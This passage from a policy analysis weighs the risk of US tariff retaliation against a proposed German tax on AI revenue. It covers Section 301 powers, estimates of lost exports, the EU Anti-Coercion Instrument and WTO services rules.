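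An immediate 100% tariff on all German goods would have a weak legal basis. Section 301 allows a tariff that high but not that quickly, and the other general tariff powers have lower limits. Cars are the exception because Trump already taxes imported cars under Section 232, and he could probably raise that tariff much faster than he could introduce a new one. A company could argue in court that a German tax on chatbots has nothing to do with American national security, but carmakers would have to pay the tariff while the case went on.

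In July Trump also announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU's fines on technology companies, a day after the European Commission fined Google €890 million. On 25 November USTR proposed the excess-capacity tariffs. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that they would be capped at 15% for the EU, including existing duties, in line with the 2025 deal. In early December the excess-capacity tariffs were still a proposal, while the forced-labor tariffs and the separate tariffs on cars and steel were in force.

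### Whether the midterm elections weakened the threat

Siegfried Mureșan, who negotiates the EU budget for the European Parliament, told Politico in November 2026 that American trade threats had become less likely after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* treats his remark as a sign of new European courage. Some evidence supports the argument. In a post-election Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of respondents supported efforts to repeal Trump's tariffs, which have raised prices for American consumers. Courts have also cut back his tariff program twice in 2026 (Almazora, 2026, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*).

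But even after the elections, the president can impose a Section 301 tariff without a vote in Congress. If he vetoed a law to stop him, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto. Three weeks after the elections, he proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners. The next day, while EU leaders were meeting in Brussels, the State Department said it rejected any EU-wide digital services tax (Kitson, 2026, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*).

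Opposition to digital taxes also extends beyond Trump and his allies. The tariffs of June 2021 came from a Democratic administration. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress pressed Trump in July 2026 to open a case over the EU's rules for online platforms. Those rules are not taxes, but they affect many of the same American companies. The midterms may have made a 100% tariff less likely, since it would raise prices sharply, but they are a much weaker reason for Germany to expect no response at all.

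### What Germany could lose

Germany exported goods worth a little under €150 billion to the United States in 2025, including roughly €20 billion in cars. How much it could lose depends mainly on whether the United States would match its response to the size of the tax, as it did in 2021, or use cars as leverage. The table compares the possible responses with a 3% AI tax that raises €162 million a year, the middle estimate, and assumes that exports stay the same.

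| American response | Exports affected | Annual tariff bill |
|---|---|---|
| 25% tariff sized to match the tax | €0.65bn | €0.16bn |
| 10 more percentage points on cars | €20bn | €2bn |
| 10 more percentage points on all goods | €150bn | €15bn |

The matching tariff would affect less than half a percent of German exports to the United States. A 10-point increase in the car tariff would cost about twelve times what the AI tax raised, and an increase of 0.8 percentage points would cost as much as the tax raised. If the government thought the chance of the 10-point increase in any year was above 8%, the expected cost of the tariff would exceed the tax revenue.

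These bills overstate Germany's loss in one way, because American importers pay the tariff and can pass part of it on to buyers. If German carmakers cut their prices enough to absorb half the tariff, they would lose €1 billion a year, still about six times the tax revenue. But they would also sell fewer cars, which the table leaves out.

An American fee on services could also hurt German companies such as SAP, which earns around a third of its revenue in the United States, or roughly €11 billion a year. A 3% fee on that revenue would cost SAP about €330 million, twice what Germany would collect from all AI developers together.

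A digital tax like the French or Austrian one would give Germany more revenue to weigh against the risk of US retaliation, but even the €1.25 billion a year it might raise would not cover the cost of a 10-point increase in the car tariff. Costa's EU levy would save Germany about as much, but the United States would find it harder to single out German cars over a tax that all 27 member states had approved.

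The comparison weighs against any German digital tax if the German government expects the harshest American response. Experience so far suggests a milder one. France has collected its tax for seven years, and Austria, Italy and Spain have collected theirs for five or more. Germany is more exposed than Austria, though, because its car exports give an American president an obvious target. It is also unclear how much Germany would gain by not introducing a tax. Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026) traces the excess-capacity cases to the US government's effort to replace the tariffs it lost in court, so Germany faces new tariffs even without a digital tax.

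### How the EU could answer

Germany cannot impose its own tariffs, because the EU sets trade policy for its members. The strongest EU response would be the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. A threat to put tariffs on German cars unless the Bundestag repealed an AI tax would fit that definition closely.

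The European Commission would have up to four months to examine the case. Member states would then decide, normally within about two months, whether it amounted to coercion. They would not need unanimity, so Ireland alone could not block the decision, although it can block an EU tax. If talks with the United States failed, the Commission could propose tariffs, shut American companies out of public contracts, or restrict their services and intellectual property rights. The option to restrict services matters because the United States sells more services to the EU than it buys from it.

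The EU did not use the instrument during the 2025 tariff dispute, and it suspended its planned tariffs on €93 billion of American goods after reaching a deal. Other member states might be even less willing to risk a trade war over a tax whose revenue went only to Germany. France and Italy would have some reason to help, since American tariffs over a German tax would put their own digital taxes at greater risk.

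### World trade rules

A Section 301 tariff would itself probably break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States has promised not to charge more than agreed maximum tariffs and to take disputes to the WTO before retaliating. A WTO panel ruled against American Section 301 tariffs on China in 2020. The United States appealed, but it had already blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, so nobody could hear the appeal and the ruling never took effect. Germany and the EU could expect the same outcome if they challenged a tariff at the WTO.

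Whether the AI tax would break WTO rules is less certain. Under the WTO's services agreement (GATS), a country that has opened a service sector must treat foreign suppliers no worse than similar domestic ones. The EU made broad commitments for computer services and advertising in the 1990s. WTO panels have interpreted such commitments to include newer ways of delivering a service, so they probably cover access to AI.

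Equal wording would not be a complete defense, because GATS also prohibits rules that are worded the same for everyone but put foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. American lawyers could argue that a €750 million threshold does this if OpenAI pays and Black Forest Labs does not. Germany could reply, as it would under EU law, that the threshold exempts smaller companies from every country. No WTO panel has ruled on a digital services tax. A broad tax with one threshold for everyone looks defensible, but it would be very hard to defend a tax designed to spare European developers.

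GATS contains an exception for differences in treatment that help a country collect direct taxes fairly and effectively. But Germany could hardly rely on it after arguing that the AI tax is not a tax on income and so falls outside its tax treaties.

The United States would have little reason to bring the case to the WTO, where it would have to persuade independent panelists. Under Section 301, its own trade office investigates the complaint and decides on it.

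### Whether AI would be a likelier target than advertising

A German AI tax would probably provoke a stronger American reaction than a German advertising tax. An executive order from January 2025 makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Germany would also be taxing a product for which American companies have few large foreign competitors. The United States could easily adapt its earlier findings, because an AI tax would likewise have high thresholds, apply to revenue and fall mostly on American companies. And Germany would be acting first and alone, whereas with an advertising tax it would be joining several other European countries.

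The smaller sums involved help the AI tax's case. A US response in proportion to €162 million would be minor, and the companies concerned would save less from a trade dispute than Google or Meta would in a dispute over advertising taxes. The bill in the US House that would tax AI revenue at 3% could also help. It is far from becoming law, but if Congress passed it, USTR would struggle to call a German tax at the same rate unreasonable. USTR could still call the German tax discriminatory if only American companies paid it.

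How ministers present the tax could therefore affect the American response. Wildberger described a tax on revenue from a technology and named no company, which makes it easier to defend than a tax announced as a charge on American tech groups. But he also complained about companies that earn money in Germany without paying tax there, and USTR could quote that complaint in its findings, as it used French references to a "GAFA tax".
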